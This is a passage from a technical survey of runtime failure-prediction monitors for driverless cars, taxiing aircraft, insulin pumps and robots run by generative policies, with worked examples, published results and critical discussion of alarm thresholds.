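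The probes were small networks, and a more complex probe might extract something useful from the internals. The audit also covered only two driving networks and did not test disagreement between ensemble members, which is a different kind of signal. Still, the result is encouraging for black-box monitors, which may lose little by not using the internals.

These classifiers predicted errors in single frames of recorded drives, and most of the errors were not crashes. They did least well at predicting close approaches to other road users, the error in the table most closely related to a collision. The LaneSegNet score can also miss serious mistakes, because it measures only lanes that the network found and matched to real ones. If the network leaves out a lane but draws the others accurately, the frame counts as a success.

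## Forecasting the physical state of the system

A forecasting monitor predicts a physical quantity, such as a car's distance to the edge of its lane, and raises an alarm if the forecast crosses a limit. For the distance to the lane edge, that limit is zero. Novelty and uncertainty scores have no built-in limit, so engineers have to find out from test data which values are dangerous.

### Time to collision

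The simplest forecast is time to collision, the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives a time to collision of 3 seconds.

This assumes that the closing speed stays constant. Suppose the car in front is braking, so that the closing speed rises by 4 metres per second every second. The gap then shrinks by 10t + 2t² metres in t seconds, and the cars touch when

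10t + 2t² = 30, so t ≈ 2.1 seconds

The driver has almost a second less than the simple formula indicates. The formula can also overstate the danger. If the car behind is already braking and the closing speed falls by 2 metres per second every second, the gap shrinks by only 25 metres and the cars never touch. The formula still gives a time to collision of 3 seconds at the start, so a monitor that uses it may raise a false alarm.

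### Adding acceleration with Taylor polynomials

Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, generalised this calculation. Their monitor predicts each part of the system's state, such as its position, with a Taylor polynomial, which extends a curve using its current rates of change:

x(t + s) ≈ x(t) + x′(t)·s + x″(t)·s²/2! + … + x⁽ˡ⁾(t)·sˡ/l!

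Here s is how far ahead the monitor predicts, and l is the degree of the polynomial. Time to collision corresponds to degree 1, and the braking example to degree 2.

The black-box monitor estimates the rates of change from recent measurements. Suppose it measures the gap every half second and obtains 38, 34.5 and 30 metres. The gap closed at 7 metres per second in the first interval and 9 in the second, so the closing speed is rising by 4 metres per second every second. Solving 9t + 2t² = 30 gives 2.2 seconds until the gap closes. The correct time is 2.1 seconds. The estimate is too long because it uses the average speed over the last interval, 9 metres per second, when the true speed has already reached 10. Measuring every tenth of a second reduces the error to about 0.02 seconds. Fitting a parabola to the three measurements would give the correct speed, but Henzinger and colleagues leave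 more accurate estimates of this kind to future work.

They also prove a bound on the prediction error. For a forecast T seconds ahead from measurements τ seconds apart, the error grows at most in proportion to Tˡ⁺¹ + τ. The first term comes from the rates of change that the polynomial leaves out. If B is the largest value of the next one, this part of the error is at most

B·Tˡ⁺¹ / (l + 1)!

For degree 2, B is the largest jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If the jerk never exceeds 6 metres per second cubed, this part of the error is at most T³ metres. That is 12.5 centimetres for a forecast half a second ahead, but 8 metres for a forecast two seconds ahead.

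The proof assumes smooth motion, so it does not cover impacts or sudden switches between controllers. B also covers the period the monitor is trying to predict, so engineers can calculate the bound only if they already know a physical limit on the motion. For a true black box, the bound explains why long forecasts go wrong but does not provide a safety margin.

The researchers tested the monitor on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car, which had to stay at least half a metre from the track boundaries. Some controllers followed a planned path, while others steered towards the largest open space. The table compares the Taylor monitor with time to collision, using rates calculated from the published counts.

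| Controller and horizon | Monitor | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned path, 0.5 s | Taylor | 99.9% | 1.4% | 88% |
| Planned path, 0.5 s | Time to collision | 95.4% | 4.2% | 70% |
| Planned path, 1 s | Taylor | 99.1% | 9.9% | 51% |
| Planned path, 1 s | Time to collision | 87.0% | 23.6% | 27% |
| Open space, 0.5 s | Taylor | 99.3% | 5.4% | 73% |
| Open space, 0.5 s | Time to collision | 80.8% | 1.8% | 87% |
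| Open space, 1 s | Taylor | 99.7% | 26.2% | 36% |
| Open space, 1 s | Time to collision | 91.1% | 19.8% | 40% |

On planned paths, the Taylor monitor was better in every respect. The controllers that steered towards open space moved less smoothly, and with them the monitor caught more violations but raised more false alarms. A polynomial that extends a brief jerk of the steering wheel often predicts a turn that doesn't happen.

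The second test used a simplified model of an F-16 fighter that had to stay between 1,000 and 45,000 feet. Both monitors caught every violation, and the Taylor monitor raised about one-fifteenth as many false alarms as the other. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the published counts of real violations differ between the two monitors, although the flights should be the same.

The calculations took about one or two milliseconds, but the warnings on the racing car came at most a second ahead. That is much less than the three seconds studies of simulated cars usually allow for a person to react.

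### Learning to forecast from recordings

A polynomial only extends recent motion, so it can't take into account how a steering network usually behaves in fog, for example. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, trained neural networks on recordings of the system in use to make the forecast.

Their main example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera. A network called TinyTaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle, and a simple controller steers accordingly. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the line, so the safety metric, the quantity to forecast, is

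y = |distance from the centreline| − 5 metres

A violation occurs when y reaches zero. The forecaster receives the recent values of y, TinyTaxiNet's recent outputs, the time of day, the cloud cover, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. It does not need access to TinyTaxiNet's weights or training data.

The model forecasts a range of possible values for each of the next three seconds, expressed as quantiles. If the 95% quantile is −0.4 metres, the model gives a 95% probability that the aircraft will be at least 0.4 metres inside the limit. Suppose that for the third second the median is −1.2 metres, the 95% quantile is −0.4 metres and the 99.5% quantile is +0.1 metres. A monitor that uses the 99.5% quantile raises an alarm, and one that uses either of the others does not.

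To learn a quantile q, a network can train with a lopsided penalty:

penalty = q × (y − ŷ) if the true value y is above the forecast ŷ, and (1 − q) × (ŷ − y) if it is below

At q = 0.95, a forecast one metre too low has a loss of 0.95, and one a metre too high has a loss of 0.05. Training therefore pushes the forecast up until only about 5% of the true values lie above it. This share may differ on new data, which conformal calibration is meant to correct.

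Sharifi and colleagues chose three seconds as the minimum time a person needs to take over. They generated 1,996 taxiing runs of about 200 seconds each in the flight simulator X-Plane, and also set a limit of 5 degrees on the aircraft's angle to the centreline. For driving, they reused 175 recorded episodes of DAVE-2 from the ThirdEye experiments, averaging 17.5 seconds each.

The study compared four forecasters. Seq2Seq and MQCNN use convolutional networks, which detect short patterns in the recent data. DeepAR predicts one second at a time and feeds each prediction into the next. The Temporal Fusion Transformer uses an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each moment in the past, and predicts all three seconds at once. The table gives recall, then precision, at the 99.5% quantile.

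| Forecaster | Taxiing, distance | Taxiing, angle | Driving, distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 100%, 92% | 93%, 31% | 98%, 60% |
| DeepAR | 100%, 71% | 75%, 12% | 91%, 61% |
| MQCNN | 98%, 96% | 74%, 25% | 98%, 46% |
| Seq2Seq | 97%, 97% | 56%, 26% | 96%, 50% |

The Temporal Fusion Transformer had the highest F3 score in all three tests. The choice of quantile also affected the results. In the driving test, the Transformer's median forecast caught only 63% of violations, with a precision of 88%.

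The near-perfect results for taxiing distance are less impressive than they look. In many runs, TinyTaxiNet followed an imaginary line parallel to the real one and more than 5 metres from it. The published figures imply about 49,000 windows with a violation in roughly 1,040 runs, or 47 per run, so the aircraft was probably over the limit for most of the tested stretch. The forecaster receives the latest distance, and an aircraft that is 6 metres off the line now will probably still be too far away in three seconds.

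Violations of the angle limit were much shorter, at about five windows per run, and are a better test of prediction. The best forecaster still caught 93% of them, but more than two-thirds of its alarms were false.

All the test windows also came from the last part of runs whose earlier parts were in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that a forecaster can continue a run it was partly trained on, which is easier than predicting a new one. The driving result also rests on only about 149 windows with a violation.

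### Why the Temporal Fusion Transformer did best

Sharifi and colleagues suspect that DeepAR did worse partly because its errors accumulate as each prediction feeds into the next. DeepAR also could not use the outputs of the steering or taxiing network, while the Temporal Fusion Transformer combined them with the scenario and the past values of the safety metric.

Accumulating errors cannot fully explain the difference in accuracy, because DeepAR became the most accurate model when the researchers extended the taxiing forecast from 3 to 12 seconds, even though its errors had more steps to build up. The experiment did not remove model features one at a time, so it cannot show which of them made the difference. The results support using the Temporal Fusion Transformer for short forecasts in these simulations, but not as a general rule.

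Speed may also decide the choice of model. The Temporal Fusion Transformer took about 2 milliseconds per forecast at either horizon. DeepAR's time increased with the horizon and reached 10 milliseconds for a 12-second forecast based on 36 seconds of data. One autonomous racing competition allows only 10 milliseconds for a full planning and control cycle. The Temporal Fusion Transformer took up about 175 megabytes of graphics memory and peaked at 700 megabytes. The times were measured on a data-centre processor, so a vehicle's computer may be slower.

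The researchers also looked for conditions in which the monitor itself was less reliable. Its F3 score for taxiing distance was lowest, at 0.952, on afternoons with moderate or heavy cloud. Developers can collect more training runs in such conditions, and operators can be more careful.

### Probabilities over a few simple states

Some hazards cannot be described by a single curve. For example, a household robot might be forbidden to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Its state is easier to describe with yes-or-no statements, called predicates, such as "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "ten minutes have passed".

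*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that turns recorded behaviour into such states and counts how often each one follows another. In the paper's stove example, 31 of the 184 recorded steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on", so the estimated probability of this step is about 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the system will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold.

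Here is a small invented chain. When the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, it turns the stove off and finishes safely with a probability of 0.6, or leaves with a probability of 0.4. When it is away, it returns in time with a probability of 0.7 or stays away too long with a probability of 0.3. If K and A are the probabilities of an eventual violation from the kitchen and from elsewhere, then

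K = 0.4A and A = 0.7K + 0.3

The solution is A ≈ 0.42 and K ≈ 0.17, so the probability of staying safe is 83% in the kitchen and 58% elsewhere. With a threshold of 70%, the alarm goes off as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen, while a threshold of 90% sets it off when the robot is still at the stove.

For a rule with a deadline, such as "stop within ten seconds of a yellow light", the monitor adds a countdown to the state. A violation is then a state in which the countdown has run out.

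Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in seven simulated scenarios involving traffic lights, a traffic jam and collisions. The threshold is the minimum acceptable probability of staying safe.

| Threshold | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarm rate in safe scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
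| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The abstract highlights the longest warnings, 15.84 seconds without false alarms and 38.66 seconds with a stricter threshold. But at the threshold that produced no false alarms, the monitor gave less than a second of warning in three of the seven scenarios. At the strictest threshold, it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so its long lead times are little evidence that it can predict failures.

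The other test used a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. Without a monitor, 41% of its attempts were unsafe and it completed 59% of its tasks. Stopping the robot whenever the probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe attempts to 3%, but also reduced completed tasks to 10%. Sending the model a warning and letting it revise its plan resulted in 14% unsafe attempts and 48% completed tasks. This is a much better compromise, although it depends on the model responding sensibly to the warning.

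The researchers built each chain from only 30 recorded runs. They calculated that the driving chains would need 185 to 1,016 runs for 95% confidence that the estimated probability was within ten percentage points of the true value. That guarantee would not cover errors from a poor choice of states. In the stove example, a robot that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are in the same state, so the monitor assigns them the same risk. Adding a countdown, as in the driving rules, would separate them, but the chain would need more states and more data.

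### Insulin pumps

An artificial pancreas is a device that measures the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes every five minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death, and too little damages tissue over time. The body responds slowly, so a monitor may have hours to predict harm from a faulty command.

Homa Alemzadeh's group at the University of Virginia built a monitor that checks each command before it reaches the insulin pump. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes rules that combine the glucose level, the amount of insulin still active in the body, and the direction in which each is changing. One rule forbids reducing insulin when glucose is above its target and rising while active insulin is low and falling. Experts supply the medical logic,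 and the threshold for "low" is set for each patient using simulated faults.

The monitor warned about two hours before a hazard on average. When it also corrected the commands, it prevented 54% of hazards and caused 8 new ones through false alarms. A decision tree, a standard machine-learning classifier, warned even earlier, but with the same correction method it prevented only 40% of hazards and caused 227 new ones, because it often changed the insulin dose when nothing was wrong.

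*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the group, forecasts the glucose curve itself, 30 minutes and two hours ahead. A forecast below 70 or above 180 milligrams per decilitre counts as a hazard. Training penalises the network for physically implausible forecasts, such as glucose that changes too fast.

The 30-minute forecasts missed no hazardous simulations and raised false alarms in 0.3% of safe ones in one simulator and 1.2% in the other. The two-hour forecasts missed about 1.5% of hazardous simulations and raised false alarms in 6.1% and 3.9% of safe ones. The system used both forecasts and planned a gradual return to the target range. It prevented 92.8% of hazards in 6,545 simulations, compared with 50.9% for a version that used only expert rules.

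The simulated patients did not eat or exercise during the 12-hour runs, which removes two of the main reasons glucose is hard to predict. Both studies also assumed that the glucose readings were correct or that another system had already caught any sensor fault. The group tested the forecasts on recordings from real patients, and the typical error was 6 to 8 milligrams per decilitre. It could not test hazard prediction on these recordings because they contain few hazards.

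### Named hazards and measurable quantities

A forecast gives a more useful explanation than a confidence score. A patient who reads "Glucose will fall below 70 in 25 minutes" learns what is about to go wrong and roughly how long there is to act, whereas a high novelty score indicates only that something looks unusual.

Forecasting the physical state can also avoid alarms about harmless errors. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but keeps a safe distance from it. A monitor of the object detector might raise an alarm, but a forecast of the distance would correctly show no danger.

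This advantage depends on measuring the quantity reliably while the system runs. In the taxiing experiment, the simulator supplied the aircraft's true distance from the centreline. If a monitor used TinyTaxiNet's estimate instead, an aircraft following the imaginary line would appear to be where it should be. The researchers suggest satellite positioning for a real aircraft. But if that is accurate enough for the monitor, it may also be accurate enough to steer by, which would make the camera network less important. On a road, heavy snow can hide the lane edge when a driver most needs the warning.

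Engineers must also specify the hazard in advance. In the freeway closures of 2026, the monitor would have needed a rule against entering a closed lane and a reliable measurement of where the closure began. A forecast of the distance to the lane edge would not have helped if the Waymo cars were driving between the cones.

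## Failure prediction for robots run by generative policies

Forecasting a physical quantity suits a system with one obvious number to watch, such as a car's distance to the lane edge. A robot arm that folds cloth and stacks plates has no such number, so its monitors mostly use camera images and how the robot chooses its actions.

A robot's policy is the model that chooses its actions. A generative policy samples actions from a range of plausible ones, much as an image generator can produce many pictures from one prompt. It learns that range from recordings of people doing the task. Its input is one or more camera images, usually with the positions of the robot's joints and often with a written instruction such as "stack the plates". Policies that take instructions are called vision-language-action models. Two common ones are OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0.

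Most of these policies output a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk. In a typical setting, the policy plans 16 steps, the robot carries out the first 8, and the policy then plans 16 more. The second half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one, so a monitor can compare the two. It can also sample many plans for the same image and measure how much they differ. An ordinary steering network allows neither check, because it outputs a single fixed angle for each image.

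Disagreement between plans can be harmless. If people in the recordings passed an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the policy will sample both routes, and a monitor has to distinguish this variety from disagreement that signals a likely failure.

A failure in these experiments usually means that the robot did not complete its task within a time limit, whether it dropped something or stalled. According to *SAFE* (2025), generative policies succeeded on 80–90% of attempts at tasks they had trained on, but only 30–60% of attempts at new ones. Researchers can therefore collect hundreds of failures, which is much harder with driverless cars.

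### Comparing each plan with the previous one

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built an early monitor of this kind, called Sentinel. One of its two parts, STAC, samples between 32 and 256 plans each time the robot replans, and compares them with the previous batch over the steps that both cover. One of its distance measures is

distance = (average similarity among old plans) + (average similarity among new plans) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new plans)

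The similarity of two plans is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. Suppose a robot can pass a cup on the left or the right, and plans for opposite sides have a similarity of 0.

| Old plans | New plans | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| Half left, half right | All right | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |

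STAC adds up the distances during an attempt and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Agia and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of a sample of successful attempts stayed below it. They used 50 successful attempts for each simulated task and 10 for a real one, and needed no examples of failure.

In one simulated task, two robot arms had to close a box. When the researchers changed the size of the box, the policy succeeded in 41% of attempts. STAC caught 99% of the failures with the changed boxes and raised false alarms in 7% of the successful attempts. Three novelty detectors that compared image features with those from earlier successful attempts raised an alarm in every attempt, including the successful ones.

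STAC does much worse when a policy is consistently wrong, for example when it confidently puts an object in the wrong place. It caught only 44% of failures in tests designed to produce mostly this kind. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. This model uses the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit to detect whether the robot is failing. With both parts running, Sentinel caught 93% of these failures, and the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

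GPT-4o, the vision-language model used in most of the tests, took an average of 14 seconds to reply. That may be fast enough for a robot that is stuck, but it is too slow for one that is about to knock something over.

In tests on a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel detected all 10 failures, on average 9.6 seconds into the attempt, and raised one false alarm in 10 successful attempts. Ten failures are too few to establish high recall, because a monitor that detects 74% of failures in the long run would detect all ten about 5% of the time.

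### Training on the policy's internal features

SAFE is a small white-box detector that uses the values from a policy's last internal layer. The researchers noticed that these values moved into the same region when a robot was failing, even across quite different tasks. They therefore trained one detector on successful and failed attempts at several tasks and tested it on tasks left out of training. The training labels recorded only whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong.

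In the simpler of two versions, the detector g turns the internal values e at each planning step into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

score at step t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Twenty steps at 0.1 give a score of 2, and twenty at 0.6 give 12.

Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, this version of SAFE had an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on unseen ones, where the best alternative reached 0.74. The probabilities that OpenVLA and a variant of π0 assigned to their own actions were much less useful for predicting failure, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.62. SAFE also did best on data from a real robot arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures collected for each of 13 tasks.

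SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each decision because the policy has already computed the internal values that SAFE uses. Sampling ten plans instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and its variant 2.2 times slower.

In the earlier audit of driving networks, Advani and colleagues found that internal values added nothing to a classifier that already had the other available information. The main comparison in *SAFE* cannot show whether this also holds for robots, because every alternative tested uses either the policy's internals or its actions. A detector that used only the camera images might have done as well.

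### Unfamiliar views and scattered plans

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that combines a novelty score with a measure of how scattered the sampled plans are. FIPER raises an alarm only when both are high. It needs only 50 successful attempts per simulated task or 10 per real one, without any examples of failure.

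The novelty score comes from random network distillation, which uses two networks. One has fixed random weights, so its output for any given input is arbitrary but always the same. The other learns to reproduce that output for views from successful attempts. This training doesn't cover very different views, so the gap between the two outputs tends to grow as a view becomes less like those it was trained on.

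Suppose each network outputs two numbers. For a familiar view, the random network gives (0.30, −1.20) and the trained one gives (0.31, −1.18), a distance of about 0.02. If a box of an unusual size comes into view, they might give (2.0, 0.5) and (0.8, 1.4), a distance of 1.5. FIPER applies the method to the policy's compressed description of the image, which tends to leave out details that do not affect the robot's actions.

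FIPER measures how scattered the plans are by sampling between 30 and 256 of them, depending on the task. For each future step, it divides the space around the planned gripper positions into cells and calculates the share p of plans in each cell. The entropy for that step, in bits, is −Σ p log₂ p. Sima and colleagues used the same measure, in different units, for a car's direction.

FIPER adds up the entropies of all the steps in the chunk. The example below shows why it uses entropy instead of variance. The example gives the gripper's planned sideways position at one step, with cells 4 centimetres wide.

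| Planned positions | Variance | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half at −10 cm, half at +10 cm | 100 cm² | 1 bit |
| A quarter each at −6, −2, +2 and +6 cm | 20 cm² | 2 bits |

The first robot has two clear ways around an obstacle, while the second has no clear plan. The first is more uncertain than the second when measured by variance, but less uncertain when measured by entropy. If the first robot then decides to go right, its entropy drops to 0, but STAC's distance would rise, as in the second row of the earlier table. Römer and colleagues say this rise is why STAC struggled on tasks with several valid solutions.

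FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window, so a single odd frame rarely causes an alarm. Across three simulated and two real tasks, it caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful attempts. When either score alone could trigger the alarm, it caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful attempts.

Römer and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of successful attempts without an alarm. FIPER averaged 0.78 and STAC 0.68, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. FIPER's results ranged from 0.66 for pushing blocks into boxes to 0.96 for pushing a chair, although each real task had only 20 test attempts. These scores may partly reflect how long each attempt lasted, since Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *EgoOddball* that a predictor using only a clock, with no sensor data, matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy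 on four of the five tasks.

FIPER raises no alarm when a policy handles an unfamiliar object wrongly but with little uncertainty in its actions, just as an ensemble misses an error when its networks agree on the wrong answer. Sentinel uses a vision-language model to detect this kind of failure.

### Scoring the consequence of an action

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to predict what an action will lead to before the robot carries it out, because a camera image can look normal even when the next action will tip over a mug.

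ReAP has a detector and a predictor. The detector turns the current camera images into a short list of numbers, and then turns that list into a risk between 0 and 1. The predictor uses the list and the proposed actions to estimate what the list will be after the robot carries out the next ten steps. The detector's final layers then convert the predicted list into a second risk. ReAP raises an alarm if either risk exceeds its threshold. Predicting a short list is much easier than predicting a whole image. ReAP also needs no access to the policy's internals.

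Training requires both successful and failed attempts, but nobody has to mark when a failure began. The target risk is 0 for every frame of a successful attempt and rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the course of a failed one.

Liu and colleagues tested ReAP and the earlier monitors on the same attempts. LIBERO-10 is a set of ten simulated household tasks, and RoboTwin is a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The real-world tasks were folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes, with 40 test attempts each. The table gives balanced accuracy and the computing time each monitor added to the policy's 67 milliseconds per decision. STAC does not work with OpenVLA, which plans only one step at a time.

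| Monitor | Needs failures | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, RoboTwin | Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | Real tasks, average | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAC | No | – | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 157 ms |
| FIPER | No | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 158 ms |
| SAFE | Yes | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.75 | Under 1 ms |
| ReAP | Yes | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 14 ms |

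In ReAP, the predictor takes 14 milliseconds. The detector takes about 10 milliseconds and can run on a separate processor without waiting for the policy.

ReAP had the highest balanced accuracy on the real tasks and with Fast-WAM, but FIPER beat it in two of the simulated settings and tied with it in a third. ReAP led in all four simulated settings on the paper's main measure, time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit for later alarms. An alarm halfway through a failed attempt earns half the credit of one at the start. ReAP's main advantage in simulation is therefore that it combines reasonable accuracy with earlier alarms.

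For robots, too, it is still unproven that a monitor benefits from using the policy's internal values. ReAP's detector, which uses only camera images, had a higher balanced accuracy than SAFE in three of the four simulated settings. However, Liu and colleagues had trained SAFE with their gradually rising targets. On OpenVLA, this made SAFE's alarms much earlier but reduced its balanced accuracy from 0.80, which is above the detector's 0.74, to 0.69.

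It is less clear how much ReAP gains from predicting consequences. By itself, the predictor scored only 0.005 to 0.014 higher than the detector on time-weighted accuracy. Replacing the proposed actions with actions from another attempt at the same task reduced the predictor's score on OpenVLA from 0.68 to 0.62, so it does use them. But on π0, its score stayed between 0.74 and 0.76 whether it predicted 1 step ahead or 30. If the main benefit came from predicting outcomes, the number of steps would probably matter more. The predictor may mostly be learning which actions look risky in which scenes.

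ReAP does not transfer well to new tasks either. On three LIBERO-10 tasks that were not in its training data, its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 0.68, only slightly above the 0.66 of the best alternative.

Progress monitoring has also become much faster since Sentinel. Liu and colleagues adapted RoboMeter, a 2026 model that estimates from video how much of a task a robot has completed. The adapted model took 0.11 seconds per estimate and was almost as accurate as ReAP's detector.

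### Whether the alarm comes before the failure

Many papers on these monitors use "prediction" and "detection" loosely. FIPER's average alarm came after 30% of the time limit. If a robot drops a plate after 10% of the limit, an alarm at 30% comes too late to predict the drop, even though the attempt has not officially failed yet.

Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and does not aim to predict them. *SAFE* suggests that its alarms may come before the failure, but in its two examples of failures on a real robot, the alarm sounded after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. Römer and colleagues designed FIPER for prediction, but they acknowledge that their more cautious thresholds are better suited to detection.

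To measure alarm timing on LIBERO-10, Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model estimate when each failure began. The table shows the average time between that moment and each monitor's first alarm, as a share of the attempt's length, for the failures the monitor caught. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Monitor and policy | Failures caught | False alarm rate | Average first alarm |
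| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAC, π0 | 94% | 78% | 7.6% before |
| FIPER, OpenVLA | 68% | 7% | 48.7% after |
| FIPER, π0 | 85% | 12% | 17.7% after |
| SAFE, OpenVLA | 49% | 12% | 5.0% after |
| SAFE, π0 | 84% | 11% | 1.9% after |
| ReAP, OpenVLA | 81% | 27% | 8.1% before |
| ReAP, π0 | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before |

STAC's early alarms are weak evidence that it predicts failures, because it also raised an alarm in 78% of successful attempts. False alarms may also explain part of ReAP's lead on OpenVLA. ReAP's result on π0 is the best evidence of prediction here because it had few false alarms, but the lead was small, about 24 frames in a failed attempt of 535 frames.

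FIPER's long delay on OpenVLA may partly come from the test. OpenVLA normally gives the same action every time, so the researchers had to add randomness to create the varied plans FIPER needs. The starting times are also estimates, and an average lead can hide many late alarms.

An alarm that sounds before a failure is visible may still be too late to prevent it. If a poor grip at frame 250 makes a mug start to tilt at frame 300, an alarm at frame 280 comes before the tilt but after the grip that caused it. ContactGuard, another 2026 monitor that Liu and colleagues describe, avoids part of this problem by checking each grasp just before the gripper touches the object. As in the SelfOracle experiments, the researchers only recorded ReAP's alarms, so nobody knows how many failures the warnings could have prevented.

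## Setting the alarm threshold and limiting false alarms

Most failure predictors produce a new score several times a second. To turn these scores into alarms, engineers usually smooth them and then derive a threshold from recordings of normal operation.

### Smoothing the scores

Like Kuhn's predictor for BMW, SelfOracle averages recent scores so that a brief spike does not set off an alarm. It compares the average score of the last k frames with the threshold. Suppose k is 10, the usual score is 0.03 and the threshold is 0.065. One frame at 0.09 raises the average only to 0.036. If the score jumps to 0.09 and stays there, the average passes the threshold at the sixth frame, which shortens the lead time by about half a second at the 10 to 12 frames a second used in the SelfOracle experiments.

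Giving recent frames more weight shortens the delay. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes such a filter for two-armed robots. If the weights in the example fell evenly from 10 for the newest frame to 1 for the oldest, the average would pass the threshold at the fourth frame. The drawback is that a single odd frame would raise the average to 0.041.

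Grewal and colleagues instead cut each drive into separate windows and used the highest score in each. Taking the maximum does not dilute a brief peak, so it does not shorten the lead time if the monitor checks every frame as it arrives. If the monitor waits for the window to end, the alarm can come up to one window late. A window's maximum is also more likely to be high than a single frame's score. If 1% of frames exceeded a threshold independently of each other, 26% of 30-frame windows would contain at least one such frame. Grewal and colleagues therefore fitted their thresholds to the window maxima, not to single frames.

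Römer and colleagues tested FIPER and other monitors for robot arms with windows of 1 to 50 planning steps. Longer windows made most monitors more accurate but slower. The best length was one step for FIPER's novelty score alone and 45 steps for its entropy score alone, so engineers have to tune the window length for each score.

### Fitting a gamma distribution

To choose a threshold, Stocco and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that covers only positive values, to SelfOracle's scores in nominal driving. Each score is an average of squared pixel errors, which roughly follows a gamma distribution if the errors are roughly normal. The distribution has a shape parameter α and a rate parameter β, and its mean is α/β. They chose the values of α and β that made the recorded scores most probable.

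For the steering network DAVE-2, the fit gave a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the mean score was about 0.038. If F(x) is the share of the distribution below x, the threshold for a target false alarm rate ε is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

| Target false alarm rate | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.056 |
| 1% | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 0.076 |
| 0.01% | 0.086 |

Each tenfold cut in the target false alarm rate raises the threshold by only about 0.01, so a small error in the upper tail of the curve can make the actual rate several times higher or lower. In the SelfOracle experiments, the variational autoencoder and DeepRoad both had false alarm rates close to the 5% target in nominal driving. When the target was 1%, the autoencoder's rate was 0.2% and DeepRoad's was 4.0%.

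Part of the mismatch may arise because the gamma curve describes the raw scores of single frames, whereas the measured rates count three-second windows of smoothed scores. Smoothing makes extreme values rarer, but each window has about 30 chances to exceed the threshold.

The fit also assumes that the scores are independent, but the scores of neighbouring video frames are not. At 30 miles per hour and 10 frames a second, the car moves about 1.3 metres between frames, so consecutive images are nearly identical. Stocco and colleagues recorded 124,638 training images. If a score typically persists for three seconds, those images hold about as much information as 4,000 independent ones, and the highest 1% of scores may come from a few dozen stretches of road. The average score is still easy to estimate from such data, but the estimated tail depends on which unusual places the recordings happen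 to include.

When the target false-alarm rate is very low, the threshold depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, because the data contain too few cases to check it. Grewal and colleagues tried targets as low as 1 in 100,000. Their whole evaluation set had 380,717 images, so even if every image had been a separate safe window, only about four should have exceeded the threshold for that target.

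### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming any particular distribution. Engineers set aside n successful runs and record the highest score in each. For a target false alarm rate ε, they sort these n scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 runs and a target of 5%, this is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score.

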